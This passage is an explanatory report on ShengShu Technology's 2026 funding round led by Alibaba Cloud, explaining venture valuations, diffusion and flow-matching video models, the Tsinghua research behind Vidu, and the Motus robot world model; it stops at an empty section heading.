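# Alibaba Cloud's 2 billion yuan investment round in ShengShu and the plan for a general world model

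## The deal in brief and the ideas needed to follow it

On 10 April 2026 ShengShu Technology, a Beijing company best known for the Vidu video generator, announced that it had raised about 2 billion yuan ($293 million). Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, led the round, which also included a state investment fund, an education company and several venture capital firms. Mo and Kim of Reuters reported the sum as 2 billion yuan, and Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, as "nearly" that much. ShengShu said it would spend the money on a "general world model", its term for a single model meant to understand, predict and act in both digital and physical settings. It did not say when such a system would be on sale. Vidu makes video clips from text, so the plan depends on whether a program of that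 kind can be developed into one that predicts the physical world and acts in it.

### How a funding round works

A young company that spends more than it earns can raise cash by selling new shares. The US securities regulator's staff glossary (SEC, 2024) defines a funding round as a sale of this sort to investors on the same or similar terms within a specific period. The first is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, generally at a higher price per share each time. Some companies, including ShengShu, add a plus sign (A+, B+) for a further raise before the next letter. The letters are only a convention. Series B money often goes towards larger production and more customers, according to the glossary, but ShengShu's Series B was for a system with no release date.

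One investor normally leads a funding round. Tuck School of Business' *Private Equity and Venture Capital Glossary* defines the lead investor as the one that makes the largest investment, manages the paperwork and sets the price per share, which fixes the value of the whole company. In practice, a lead may put in one of the largest sums rather than the largest. The other investors tend to accept the lead's terms, according to the Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor*, which adds that leads often help govern the company afterwards. "Led by Alibaba Cloud" therefore does not mean that Alibaba Cloud paid the full 2 billion yuan, and neither Mo and Kim nor Dou reported how much came from Alibaba.

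The price depends on the valuation, and a valuation comes in two forms. Pre-money is the agreed value of the company before the new cash arrives; post-money is the value afterwards, with the cash included. Take an invented company whose founders own all 8 million shares. Investors offer $20 million, of which the lead supplies $12 million, "at a valuation of $80 million". That phrase is ambiguous, and the ambiguity is worth a good deal of money:

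| | $80 million is pre-money | $80 million is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | $80 million | $60 million |
| Price per share | $10.00 | $7.50 |
| New shares | 2 million | about 2.67 million |
| Value after the new cash | $100 million | $80 million |
| New investors' stake | 20% | 25% |
| Founders' stake | 80% | 75% |

The fall in the founders' percentage is called dilution. In the pre-money case, it costs them nothing on paper, because they own a smaller part of a company that now has $20 million more in the bank. *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026) puts the post-money figure for ShengShu's April round above $2 billion, which would mean that the round's investors together bought less than 15% of the company.

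A headline valuation can overstate what a company is worth because it prices every share the same. Investors in these rounds usually receive preferred stock, which carries rights that the founders' common stock lacks, such as the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company. Suppose the invented company, having sold its 2 million new shares at $10, later sells for only $30 million. The investors reclaim their $20 million and the founders share the remaining $10 million, which is $1.25 for each share that the $100 million headline valuation had priced at $10. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, used the terms in legal filings to revalue 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than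 double. The 48% figure comes from American companies and can't be applied to ShengShu, but there is reason for caution wherever new shares come with better rights than old ones.

### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Vidu is a diffusion model, and the robot models that ShengShu built later are largely diffusion models too. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to generate something new.

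To a computer a clip is a long list of numbers, three colour values for every pixel of every frame. Training starts with a real clip and its caption. The program picks a noise level *s* at random between 0 and 1, draws a list of random numbers as long as the clip, and mixes the two:

x_s = (1 − s)·x + s·noise

Here x is the clean clip and x_s is the mixture. At s = 0 the mixture is the untouched clip, at s = 1 it is pure static, and at s = 0.5 it is half of each. (The noise level has nothing to do with playing time: every frame of the clip gets noisier together.) As s rises, the mixture moves along a straight line from the clip to the noise, and it moves at a constant rate:

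velocity = noise − x

The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, but not x or the noise separately. It estimates the velocity, and training adjusts its parameters to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the true velocity, noise − x, over a very large number of clips and noise levels.

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.8 and the random number drawn for it is −0.4. At s = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A network that outputs −1.2 has in effect recovered the pixel's true value, because going back from s = 0.25 to s = 0 at that velocity gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8.

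Generation runs the line backwards. The program draws pure noise at s = 1, asks the network for the velocity under the user's text prompt, moves a small distance Δ against it, and repeats until s reaches 0. *Accelerating Rectified Flow Models via Trajectory-Aware Caching*, a paper on making such models run faster, writes the step in the standard way, as *Accelerating Rectified Flow Models via Trajectory-Aware Caching* (2026) and most of the field do:

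x_(s−Δ) ≈ x_s − Δ·(estimated velocity)

With 50 equal steps, Δ is 0.02 and the network runs 50 times. Broad shapes appear first and fine detail last. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt. Developers can make the clip follow the prompt more closely by adding a term that shifts the velocity towards what the user asked for. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this guidance.

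The straight-line version goes by the name of flow matching, or rectified flow. Older diffusion models mixed clip and noise along a curved schedule and usually trained the network to output the noise instead of the velocity. The gap between the two is small. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026) treats them as two formulations of one family that differ mainly in the noise schedule and in how much weight training gives to each noise level. (That paper also counts from noise at 0 to data at 1, which flips the sign of the velocity and changes nothing else.)

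A straight path is faster because each step requires one run of a large network, and a perfectly straight path would need only one step. Real models learn curved paths. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) attributes the curvature to the network's errors and to its averaging over many pairings of noise and data. Averaging bends the path because pure static is compatible with every clip that fits the prompt. The best first estimate therefore points at a blur of all of them, and the direction changes as the picture becomes clearer.

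Straight paths alone were not enough to come first in the most careful comparison either. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) trained 61 variants on two sets of images and ranked them under many settings (1 is best). The plain straight-line method had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older noise-predicting method at 2.88. A straight-line variant that spent more of its training on intermediate noise levels, where the estimate is hardest, came first at 1.54. Its lead over the older method was largest when generation had only five steps. The study tested only still images, but ShengShu's robot model, described in the next part of this section, trains on the same velocity target.

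Sixteen seconds of full high-definition video at 24 frames a second comes to about 2.4 billion numbers, and a network would have to process all of them at every step. Developers therefore compress the video first, using a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder reduces the clip to a much smaller list of numbers, the latent form, and the decoder rebuilds the clip from it. If the encoder shrinks height and width eightfold each and time fourfold, one position in the latent form stands for 256 in the original. The program adds and removes noise only in the latent form, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels. *Vidu* (2024), the technical report on the first version of ShengShu's generator, describes compression of this kind in both space and time.

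The network that does the cleaning is usually a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It works on a sequence of tokens, each a short list of numbers representing one piece of the input. A video token typically represents a small block of the latent form, a few positions high and wide and sometimes more than one frame deep. The words of the prompt also become tokens. An operation called attention updates each token with information from the others, weighted by relevance. A block showing a hand in one frame can thus influence a block showing a cup ten frames later, and the word "cup" can influence both. Full attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons, which is one more reason to compress the video. Developers can also turn a robot's commands into tokens and put them in the same sequence.

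### What separates a video generator from a world model

Bi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Motus*, a paper on a robot model that ShengShu released as open source in December 2025, give compact definitions of both. In words instead of symbols, they are:

video generator: p(future frames | current frame, text)

world model: p(future frames | current frame, actions)

The expression p(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Both kinds of model take in the present view and produce possible continuations, with probabilities learned in training. The generator also takes in a description in words, while the world model takes in a list of actions, one for each coming moment, such as the positions a robot's arm would move through. Researchers disagree about what else a system needs to count as a "world model", but to be useful for a robot it must at least take actions as input.

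A video generator might receive a photograph of a cup standing 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, with the prompt "a hand pushes the cup towards the edge". It could produce one clip in which the cup stops short of the edge and another in which it tips over and smashes. Neither clip is an error, since both fit the prompt, and both may look entirely real.

Given the same photograph and a push of 5 centimetres, a world model should predict that the cup slides but stays on the table. With a push of 15 centimetres, it should predict that the cup goes over the edge. If it shows the cup falling in both cases, it has failed, however realistic the video looks, because its prediction did not depend on the push. A single clip can't reveal this failure, so testers need to keep the first frame fixed, change only the action, and compare each predicted outcome with what a real cup does. A robot needs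 this sensitivity to the action if it is to try out several pushes in prediction before making one.

A prompt could convey some of this information, such as "a push of 5 centimetres", and a generator that reliably followed such prompts would do part of what a world model does. But a caption rarely specifies the direction, speed and timing of a movement, and a robot's controller has to set all of them many times a second.

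Moving from the first formula to the second requires little change to the model. The noising, velocity target and transformer can stay the same, with actions replacing text among the inputs. Bi and colleagues use the noise − data target for both future frames and the robot's actions. Suitable data are harder to find. To learn the second formula directly, a network needs clips with a record of what the hand or arm was doing at each moment, and Bi and colleagues point out that most video has no such labels. Web footage of a sliding cup, for example, shows the hand and the cup but includes no record of the movements that drove them. Developers have to collect those records from real or simulated robots, or infer the motion from the pixels.

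## 2022 to 2025: the Tsinghua research behind Vidu and the company built on it

In September 2022, six months before ShengShu was founded, researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published U-ViT, the network design underlying Vidu. The first author, Bao Fan, was a doctoral student of his co-author Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua computer scientist. Bao is now ShengShu's chief technology officer and Zhu its chief scientist. In 2023 largely the same group published UniDiffuser, which introduced a technique that ShengShu later reused in its robot models.

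### U-ViT and the network it replaced

In 2022 most image diffusion models used a U-Net to estimate the noise. A U-Net treats the picture as a grid, which it shrinks in stages, processes in coarse form and then enlarges. Shortcuts carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. In *All are Worth Words*, Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022) kept the shortcuts and replaced most of the rest with a transformer.

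An autoencoder compresses a 256 × 256 pixel picture to a 32 × 32 grid, and U-ViT cuts the noisy grid into 2 × 2 patches, which gives 256 tokens. The noise level (the paper calls it the time, or timestep) becomes one more token. The condition becomes a single token if it is a label such as "goldfish", or a string of tokens if it is a caption. All the tokens go into one transformer, and the network computes its noise estimate from the patch tokens at the end.

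The largest version has 29 layers. Each layer passes its output to the next, and 14 long links also connect layer 1 directly to layer 29, layer 2 to layer 28, and so on, leaving only layer 15 without one. Bao and colleagues reasoned that the network has to predict the noise accurately at every point in the image, and that the long links help by carrying fine detail directly to later layers.

Bao and colleagues tested different ways for the links to combine early and late outputs, using CIFAR10, a set of tiny images. Adding the early output to the late one brought no benefit, since transformer layers already add their input to their output. Placing the two side by side and using a learned linear map to reduce them to the original size worked best. When the researchers removed the information about each patch's position, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures.

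They judged quality by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better. These are their scores beside those of a U-Net. For captions the U-Net is a baseline of their own, and for labels it is the best U-Net result they list:

| Test | U-ViT | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from captions (MS-COCO), 256 × 256 | 5.48 | 7.32 |
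| Pictures from labels (ImageNet), 256 × 256 | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Pictures from labels (ImageNet), 512 × 512 | 4.05 | 3.85 |
| Pictures from labels (ImageNet), 64 × 64 | 4.26 | 1.36 |

The caption test is the fairest of the four, because Bao and colleagues trained both networks themselves and changed little else. The U-Net had 53 million parameters and this U-ViT had 58 million; a smaller U-ViT with 45 million still scored 5.95. Given the caption "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball", the U-Net drew neither bat nor ball, the smaller U-ViT drew the ball, and the larger one drew both. Bao and colleagues suspected the U-ViTs did better because words and image patches interact at every layer of a U-ViT but only at certain layers of a U-Net.

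The ImageNet rows compare U-ViT with other groups' models, which differ in size and training. U-ViT does worse in two of the three comparisons. Its worst result came at 64 × 64 resolution, where it worked directly on pixels. This weakness matters little for Vidu, which works on compressed video.

### The claim to be first

ShengShu presents U-ViT as the first design to merge diffusion with a transformer, and 钟 repeats that it was a world first. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the obvious rival, the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), that December. U-ViT came three months earlier, so the claim holds against DiT.

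Older work that the U-ViT paper itself cites contradicts that claim. *Vector Quantized Diffusion Model for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021), largely by Microsoft researchers, applied diffusion to discrete image codes instead of continuous numbers, and Bao and colleagues describe its backbone as a transformer. In August 2022, a month before U-ViT, Yang, Shih and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a single standard vision transformer in *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model*, and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before. Their model worked poorly, with an FID of 20.2 on CIFAR10 against 3.17 for a standard U-Net model, and they conceded that its pictures were worse. U-ViT scored 3.11 on the same test with four times as many parameters. The narrower claim that U-ViT was the first of these early transformer designs to match U-Nets of similar size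 would be accurate.

DiT has no long links. It also uses the noise level and the label to rescale and shift the values inside each layer, instead of adding them to the sequence as tokens. Bao and colleagues found that a noise-level token worked better than rescaling. Peebles and Xie found the reverse. Partway through training, their version with tokens had nearly twice the FID of their best rescaling version. But their models had no long links, used far larger images, and started with each layer passing its input through unchanged, which helped a good deal. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which method is better. The final FIDs on ImageNet at 256 × 256 were 2.27 for DiT and 2.29 for U-ViT.

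The DiT paper stood out for its study of scale. Peebles and Xie trained 12 models and found that FID fell steadily as the computation per image rose, whether they enlarged the network or used more and smaller patches. Bao and colleagues had seen the gains from adding layers level off at 13, though only in short runs on tiny images. Other developers mostly followed DiT. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as the foundation of OpenAI's video generator Sora and of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Peebles later co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 report on Sora, "Video generation models as world simulators". Some models still use the long links. *i1* (2026), a paper on an open image generator, reports tests of several other ways to arrange them, none of which consistently beat the default.

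### UniDiffuser: one noise level for each kind of data

An ordinary text-to-image model handles one kind of request, a picture to fit some words. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*, wanted a single network for every combination of picture and text, and they got it with a small change to the training. A normal diffusion model adds noise only to the picture. Their model, UniDiffuser, adds noise to both the picture and its caption, and draws a separate noise level *t* for each, from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise). The network receives both noisy items and both levels, and training shrinks the squared error

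‖ network(noisy picture, noisy caption, t_picture, t_caption) − [picture noise, caption noise] ‖²

Suppose the training pair is a photograph of a cup and the caption "a white cup near the edge of a table". One draw might give t_picture = 800 and t_caption = 50. The photograph is then mostly static and the caption almost intact, so the network does best by using the words to guess what the photograph showed. With the levels swapped, it has to work out the caption from the photograph. At 500 and 500, it has to use each damaged item to repair the other. After enough draws it has practised every mixture, and the user picks a task just by setting the levels:

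| Task | Picture noise level | Caption noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from caption | falls from 1,000 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| Caption from picture | stays at 0 | falls from 1,000 to 0 |
| Picture and caption together | falls from 1,000 to 0 | falls in step with it |
| Picture with no caption | falls from 1,000 to 0 | stays at 1,000 |

A level of 0 therefore means the model takes that input as given, a level of 1,000 means it ignores the input, and equal levels mean it generates both. The model processes the caption as a list of numbers, which GPT-2, a small language model, turns back into words. The backbone is a lightly modified U-ViT, which suits the job because it already treats all its inputs as tokens.

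The setting in the last row of the table also makes it easy to push a picture closer to its caption, a technique called guidance. The program runs the network once with the clean caption and once with pure noise in its place, then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. UniDiffuser doesn't need the special training with blank captions that other models need for this, because it has already learned to ignore a caption at noise level 1,000.

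Training took about 28 days on 88 Nvidia A100 chips and used image-caption pairs from the web. When generating images from captions, UniDiffuser had an FID of 9.71 (lower is better), ahead of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 at 10.39 and its closest general-purpose rival, Versatile Diffusion, at 10.09, but behind Stable Diffusion at 8.59. The extra tasks therefore did little harm to its performance on the main one. It was weaker at writing captions, which Bao and colleagues admitted did not read smoothly. They blamed this mainly on messy text in the training data.

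Motus, the robot model of December 2025, uses the same method with a list of arm movements in place of the caption and the next few seconds of video in place of the picture. The network also always receives the current camera view. If the movements stay at noise level 0 while the program removes noise from the video, the network predicts what those movements will lead to. This is p(future frames | current frame, actions), the definition of a world model. If the video stays at maximum noise while the program removes noise from the movements, the network generates movements from the camera view alone. If the program removes noise from both together, the network produces a plan and a prediction of its outcome.

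The noise levels determine what the network predicts and from which inputs, but they don't make its predictions depend on the movements. UniDiffuser was also trained on around 2 billion paired examples in its first stage, and video with recorded movements is far scarcer.

### The founding and the money before 2026

ShengShu was founded in March 2023. Zhu, Bao and another researcher, Pu Shi, already list the company alongside Tsinghua as an affiliation in the conference version of the UniDiffuser paper.

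Reports differ on who founded ShengShu. Mo and Kim name only Zhu. Yicai Global (2023) named three organisations: the AI company RealAI, the payments group Ant (an Alibaba affiliate), and Baidu Ventures, an investment firm started by the search company Baidu. TMTPost's *Ant Group and Baidu Jointly Invest in AIGC company Shengshu AI* (2023) describes RealAI as a Tsinghua company and says the three incubated ShengShu together. These accounts are compatible, because the research came from Zhu's group and the companies supplied money and management, including the first chief executive, Tang Jiayu, a former RealAI vice president.

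In June 2023 Ant led an angel round, a very early investment, of nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Baidu Ventures and a smaller firm, Zhuoyuan Capital, also took part. Yicai Global and TMTPost both reported a valuation of $100 million but did not say whether it included the new money. The difference is small, since the new investors would have bought about 14% of the company if it did and 12% if it did not.

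ShengShu told TMTPost that it was building applications for making images and 3D objects. Video was not yet its business. It said its image generator had passed the base level of Stable Diffusion and would probably pass the latest version of Midjourney, a popular image service, within the year. UniDiffuser had scored slightly worse than Stable Diffusion a few months earlier. The company may have had a better model by June, but it gave no figures.

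After OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, investors soon put money into Chinese video companies. Caixin's *New Funding Flows in for China Startup Rivaling OpenAI’s Sora* (2024) reported that ShengShu closed two rounds within three months. Baidu and a Beijing government-backed AI fund led the second, a "Pre-A" round in June that raised several hundred million yuan, though ShengShu did not disclose the exact sum. According to 钟, the company had completed eight rounds by August 2026, three of them in 2026, so the other five came before that year.

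### What ShengShu showed in April 2024

ShengShu unveiled Vidu in April 2024 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The technical report, *Vidu*, describes a diffusion model that makes 1080p clips of up to 16 seconds in a single generation. Earlier video diffusion models mostly used U-Nets and made clips of a fixed length, such as four seconds.

Vidu's design extends U-ViT to video. The network cuts the compressed video into three-dimensional patches and treats the patches, the prompt and the noise level as tokens. It keeps U-ViT's long skip connections. Because a transformer accepts sequences of any length, ShengShu could train one network on clips of many lengths and on still images, which it treated as one-frame videos.

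People could not label so many clips by hand, so ShengShu trained a separate model to describe what happens in a video and used it to caption the entire training set. The training data contained only videos and these captions, with no record of the forces or movements that produced each scene. When a user types a prompt, Vidu first rewrites it into the style that the video model handles best.

The technical report's evidence consists of selected frames. They show an orange cat turning in front of the camera with its fur overlapping correctly, cuts between camera angles, zooms and pans, moody lighting, and a rabbit on a snowboard. Sora was not open to the public, so ShengShu compared the two systems by giving Vidu two of the prompts that OpenAI had published and printing frames from both. ShengShu concluded in the abstract that Vidu was "on par with Sora" and in the body of the report that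 it was comparable "to some extent". Two prompts are too few to support either claim, and both companies had chosen which of their own results to show.

The technical report gives no quality scores, blind viewer comparisons or failure rate for generations. It also omits the number of parameters, the amount of training video and the compression ratio. Knowing the ratio would help explain a lot about how the system works. If Vidu's autoencoder shrank height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and each patch covered 2 × 2 positions in one compressed frame, a 16-second clip at 24 frames a second would come to about 780,000 tokens, compared with 256 for a U-ViT picture. Full attention over that many tokens would take an extremely large amount of computation, so Vidu probably compressed much harder or used larger patches.

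One experiment, which ShengShu called "video prediction", came close to the world-model question. ShengShu gave Vidu one or more opening frames and a prompt, at a lower resolution, and had it generate what came next. The two examples printed in the report are a chrysanthemum resting on a wooden surface and a calm mountain lake at sunset. Almost nothing happens in either scene, and neither involves an action. The report also includes no real continuation to compare with the generated one.

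ShengShu acknowledged that Vidu sometimes got small details wrong and that interactions between different subjects in a scene "sometimes" broke physical laws. Vidu was therefore weak at depicting interactions such as a hand pushing a cup, which a robot would need it to get right. ShengShu expected further scaling to fix both problems. Peebles and Xie offer some support for that, since more computation improved their images. But they judged the images by FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group, so a model's FID could improve without the model learning how objects move when pushed.

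### Other Chinese video models before Vidu

According to Mo and Kim, no Chinese company had brought out a video generator before ShengShu launched Vidu. Two earlier models bear on this.

CogVideo appeared in 2022, with open code. According to *FETV*, a 2023 benchmark paper, it had 9.4 billion parameters and was trained on 5.4 million captioned videos at only 160 × 160 pixels. It generated video as discrete codes rather than by diffusion. One transformer wrote the codes for a few key frames in sequence, much as a chatbot writes words, and another filled in the frames between them. CogVideo was Chinese, but it came from researchers at Tsinghua, so it doesn't contradict a statement about companies.

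In August 2023, eight months before Vidu's launch, *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, all at Alibaba Group) described a text-to-video diffusion model with public code and an online demonstration. Alibaba, which led ShengShu's round in 2026, had therefore released a video generator before ShengShu did.

ModelScope's model was far more modest. It had 1.7 billion parameters and produced 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels, or two seconds of video at eight frames a second. In Alibaba's own test, it beat CogVideo by 550 to 1,294 on FVD, a version of FID for video (lower is better). Wang and colleagues built it by adding layers for time to Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Its attention handles space and time separately, so a position in one frame can draw directly on the rest of that frame or on the same position in other frames. To follow a cup sliding across a table, the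 network has to pass information through several layers. In a U-ViT, any patch can draw directly on any other patch in any frame.

Vidu was early among the long, high-definition video generators that Chinese companies brought out after Sora, and it may well have been the first shown in public. Kuaishou, which runs a short-video app, launched its Kling generator in June 2024, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Jimeng in July. But Vidu went online worldwide only in July, when people could already try Kling. It is defensible to call ShengShu the first Chinese company to announce a Sora-style model, but not to make Mo and Kim's broader claim.

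### Vidu as a product, to the end of 2025

After the global launch, ShengShu offered Vidu through a website, an app and an API, which lets other companies' software request clips directly. It came to promote reference-to-video generation above Vidu's other features. A user uploads pictures of a character, a prop and a setting, and Vidu makes a clip that preserves their appearance. Someone making a series of advertisements needs the same face and the same bottle in every shot, but with a text prompt alone, both change slightly each time.

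The April 2024 report contains an early form of reference-to-video. ShengShu trained Vidu further on a few photographs of a particular dog until a made-up symbol stood for that dog, then used the symbol in prompts. Vidu also showed the dog correctly in motion, though the training used only still images. Retraining for each new subject would be too slow for a product. With reference-to-video, the user only has to upload pictures. This is fairly natural for a network like U-ViT, because reference pictures can become tokens just as the words of a prompt do.

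Keeping an object's appearance steady is also somewhat useful for a world model, since a cup shouldn't change shape when a hand passes in front of it. But the feature only concerns appearance, so a cup in a clip can keep every scratch and still slide the wrong distance.

Luo Yihang, who had run AI solutions at ByteDance's cloud computing business, Volcano Engine, became ShengShu's chief executive around March 2025. 钟 presents the appointment as a way to bring commercial experience into a company with an academic character. ShengShu then released two new generations of its model during 2025, Vidu Q1 and Vidu Q2, and Vidu Q3 in January 2026.

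ShengShu claims that its users and revenue both grew tenfold in 2025, but it gives no starting figure for either. Revenue could have grown from 10 million yuan to 100 million or from 100 million to 1 billion, and an investor would value those two companies very differently. The user figure also doesn't separate paying customers from people who tried the free version once.

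## December 2025: Motus and the step from video to robot control

Recordings that include a robot's commands are scarce. *Vidar* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Zhu's group, puts typical collections of human demonstrations at tens to hundreds of hours, compared with hundreds of thousands of hours for Internet video. Somebody has to steer a robot through every demonstration, and the recording is of limited use for a different robot, because its arms may have different joints and ranges of motion. If a network could learn from video how cups slide and towels fold, the scarce recordings would only have to teach it which commands produce which movements. A company that already had a video generator therefore had good reason to try robots next.

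Vidar, which Tsinghua and ShengShu released in July 2025, used a video generator to turn camera views and an instruction into a clip of the robot doing the task. A much smaller network then worked out the arm positions from each frame. Feng and colleagues trained the generator on about 750,000 robot recordings and adapted it to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with 20 minutes of demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 68.2% of trials on familiar tasks and 66.7% on new ones, compared with at most 36.4% and 13.3% for two rival methods. These percentages are rough, since they fit totals of about 22 and 15 trials. Huanqiu's *清华×生数科技Vidar模型改写机器人训练法则!* reported that Vidar needed one-eightieth as much data as RDT, a leading robot model, but this counts only the 20 minutes of demonstrations, not the 750,000 recordings. Vidar was also slow, taking about 25 seconds on eight high-end chips to generate a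 7.5-second plan, which the robot then carried out without checking new camera images. A follow-up, *Vidarc* (2025), added closed-loop control, which uses new camera images to correct errors along the way.

### One network for five tasks

Motus, released in December 2025, handles video and actions in a single network. Bi and colleagues began with five tasks that robotics researchers had mostly given to separate models. The commonest robot model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to actions. An inverse dynamics model works backwards, from a series of frames to the actions that produced them, much as Vidar's smaller network did. Motus switches between all five tasks by setting separate noise levels for video and actions, as UniDiffuser did for pictures and captions:

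| Task | What the network estimates | Noise level of the video | Noise level of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | p(actions \| current frame, instruction) | stays at maximum | falls to 0 |
| World model | p(future frames \| current frame, actions) | falls to 0 | stays at 0 |
| Inverse dynamics | p(actions \| current and future frames) | stays at 0 | falls to 0 |
| Video generation | p(future frames \| current frame, instruction) | falls to 0 | stays at maximum |
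| Joint prediction | p(future frames, actions \| current frame, instruction) | falls to 0 | falls in step with it |

Bi and colleagues normally ran their robots in joint mode. In simulated tests with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded in 87.02% of trials in this mode and 83.90% in VLA mode, where the video stays pure noise and the network never generates the outcome. Predicting the video during the task therefore raised the success rate by about three percentage points. The network had learned video and actions together in both cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much that training helped.

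The inverse dynamics test gave Motus an unfair advantage. Its average squared error on 100 samples was 0.014, against 0.044 and 0.122 for two networks that Bi and colleagues trained for the test. Those networks had to predict the next 16 actions from the current image alone. In this mode Motus also receives the frames that follow, which largely reveal the actions.

World-model mode matters most for ShengShu's larger plan, but the evidence for it is thin. Bi and colleagues compared the predicted frames with real footage from two robots and reported an average structural similarity of 0.866, where 1 means identical. They gave no other model's score for comparison. Such footage mostly shows a table and background that hardly change, so a prediction can score well even if it gets a moving object, such as a cup, wrong. They reported no test that kept the first frame fixed and varied only the actions.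 Their procedure for this mode also gives the network the written instruction, which the definition of a world model leaves out. A network given the instruction "put the cube on the plate" could predict a cube on a plate while making little use of the actions.

### Three experts and a shared attention step

Motus combines three networks, which Bi and colleagues call experts. The video expert is Wan 2.2 5B, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. Alibaba had released it with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. The expert for understanding the scene and the instruction is Qwen3-VL-2B, Alibaba's open-weight model for images and text, with a small transformer added on top. The action expert is a new transformer with about 640 million parameters. Motus has about 8 billion parameters in total.

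All three experts have 30 layers. In each layer, an expert processes its own tokens with its own parameters, except in the attention step, where tokens from all three experts can use information from one another. For example, a token for the moment the gripper closes can use the video tokens that show the cup's handle and the tokens for the instruction. Bi and colleagues chose this design over a single shared set of layers so that each expert would keep its existing skills.

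In the shared attention step, a short clip produces far more tokens than a list of arm positions. Bi and colleagues warned that this imbalance makes the network overfit to video prediction and weakens its control of the arms, so they sampled the video more sparsely. Motus predicts 48 actions at 30 per second but only 8 frames at 5 per second, both covering the same 1.6 seconds. The sparser sampling reduces computation and loses little information, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

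Motus was still slow. *ResWAM* (2026), a paper on a faster robot model, lists 2.9 seconds for one Motus prediction, against 0.09 seconds for its own model. A robot running Motus at that speed would spend longer waiting for each plan than carrying it out.

### Latent actions

The video and understanding experts already had knowledge from web data, but the action expert had none, and most available video has no recorded commands to train it on. To replace the missing commands, Bi and colleagues inferred what they call latent actions from the pixels.

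They start with optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves from one frame to the next. For a gripper pushing a cup to the right, the map shows a patch of rightward movement on a still background. An autoencoder compresses the map into four tokens of 512 numbers each, and a small network then reduces those 2,048 numbers to 14. This size deliberately matches a command for the two-armed robot in the simulated tests, which also has 14 numbers according to *Faster-WAM* (2026), or seven for each arm.

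Matching the size doesn't make the numbers mean the same thing. A code of 14 numbers could describe the flow perfectly well and bear no relation to a robot's joints. So 90% of the training data for this step had no labels and served only to teach the autoencoder to rebuild the flow, while the other 10% came with real commands. The training loss has three parts:

loss = error in the rebuilt flow + λ · (real action − predicted action)² + β · (penalty on irregular codes)

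Bi and colleagues set λ to 1 and β to one millionth. The middle term pulls the codes towards real commands wherever a label exists. Some of the labelled data came from ordinary demonstrations, and some came from a robot moving its arms to random positions without a task. The random movements are easy to collect because nobody has to steer the robot.

Latent actions may contain part of the result along with the cause, because the flow map they are made from records the cup's movement as well as the gripper's. A world model that learns to predict frames from them can then get some of the answer from its input. Head-mounted cameras add another difficulty, since every turn of the wearer's head registers as movement across the whole picture. The narrow code and the labelled 10% should limit both effects, but Bi and colleagues did not measure how much of either remained.

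### The training data and the three stages

Bi and colleagues arrange their data as a pyramid, with the most plentiful and least specific material at the bottom:

| Level | Data | Recordings | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web images, text and video | already in Wan and Qwen | before stage 1 |
| 2 | People's hands at work, filmed from their own viewpoint | 230,949 | stages 1 and 2 |
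| 3 | Simulated robot demonstrations | 27,500 | stages 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Random arm movements | 1,000 | stage 2 |
| 5 | Demonstrations on several kinds of robot | 751,153 | stages 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Demonstrations on the robot to be used | 2,000 | stage 3 |

In practice, the levels do not form a regular pyramid, because level 5 is more than three times the size of level 2. One dataset from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot supplies 728,209 of the level 5 recordings.

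Stage 1 trains only the video expert, so that Wan learns what robots and working hands look like when they carry out an instruction. In stage 2, all three experts train together on video, language and latent actions, with Qwen's parameters frozen. Stage 3 replaces the latent actions with the real commands of a particular robot. The first two stages took roughly 8,000 and 10,000 hours of chip time, and the third only about 400. The approach aims to save computing time by using the first two stages for many robots and repeating only the third for each one.

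Most of the action expert's early training data came from robot recordings, with a smaller share from video of people. General Internet video is the largest source, but Bi and colleagues postponed learning latent actions from it.

### RoboTwin 2.0

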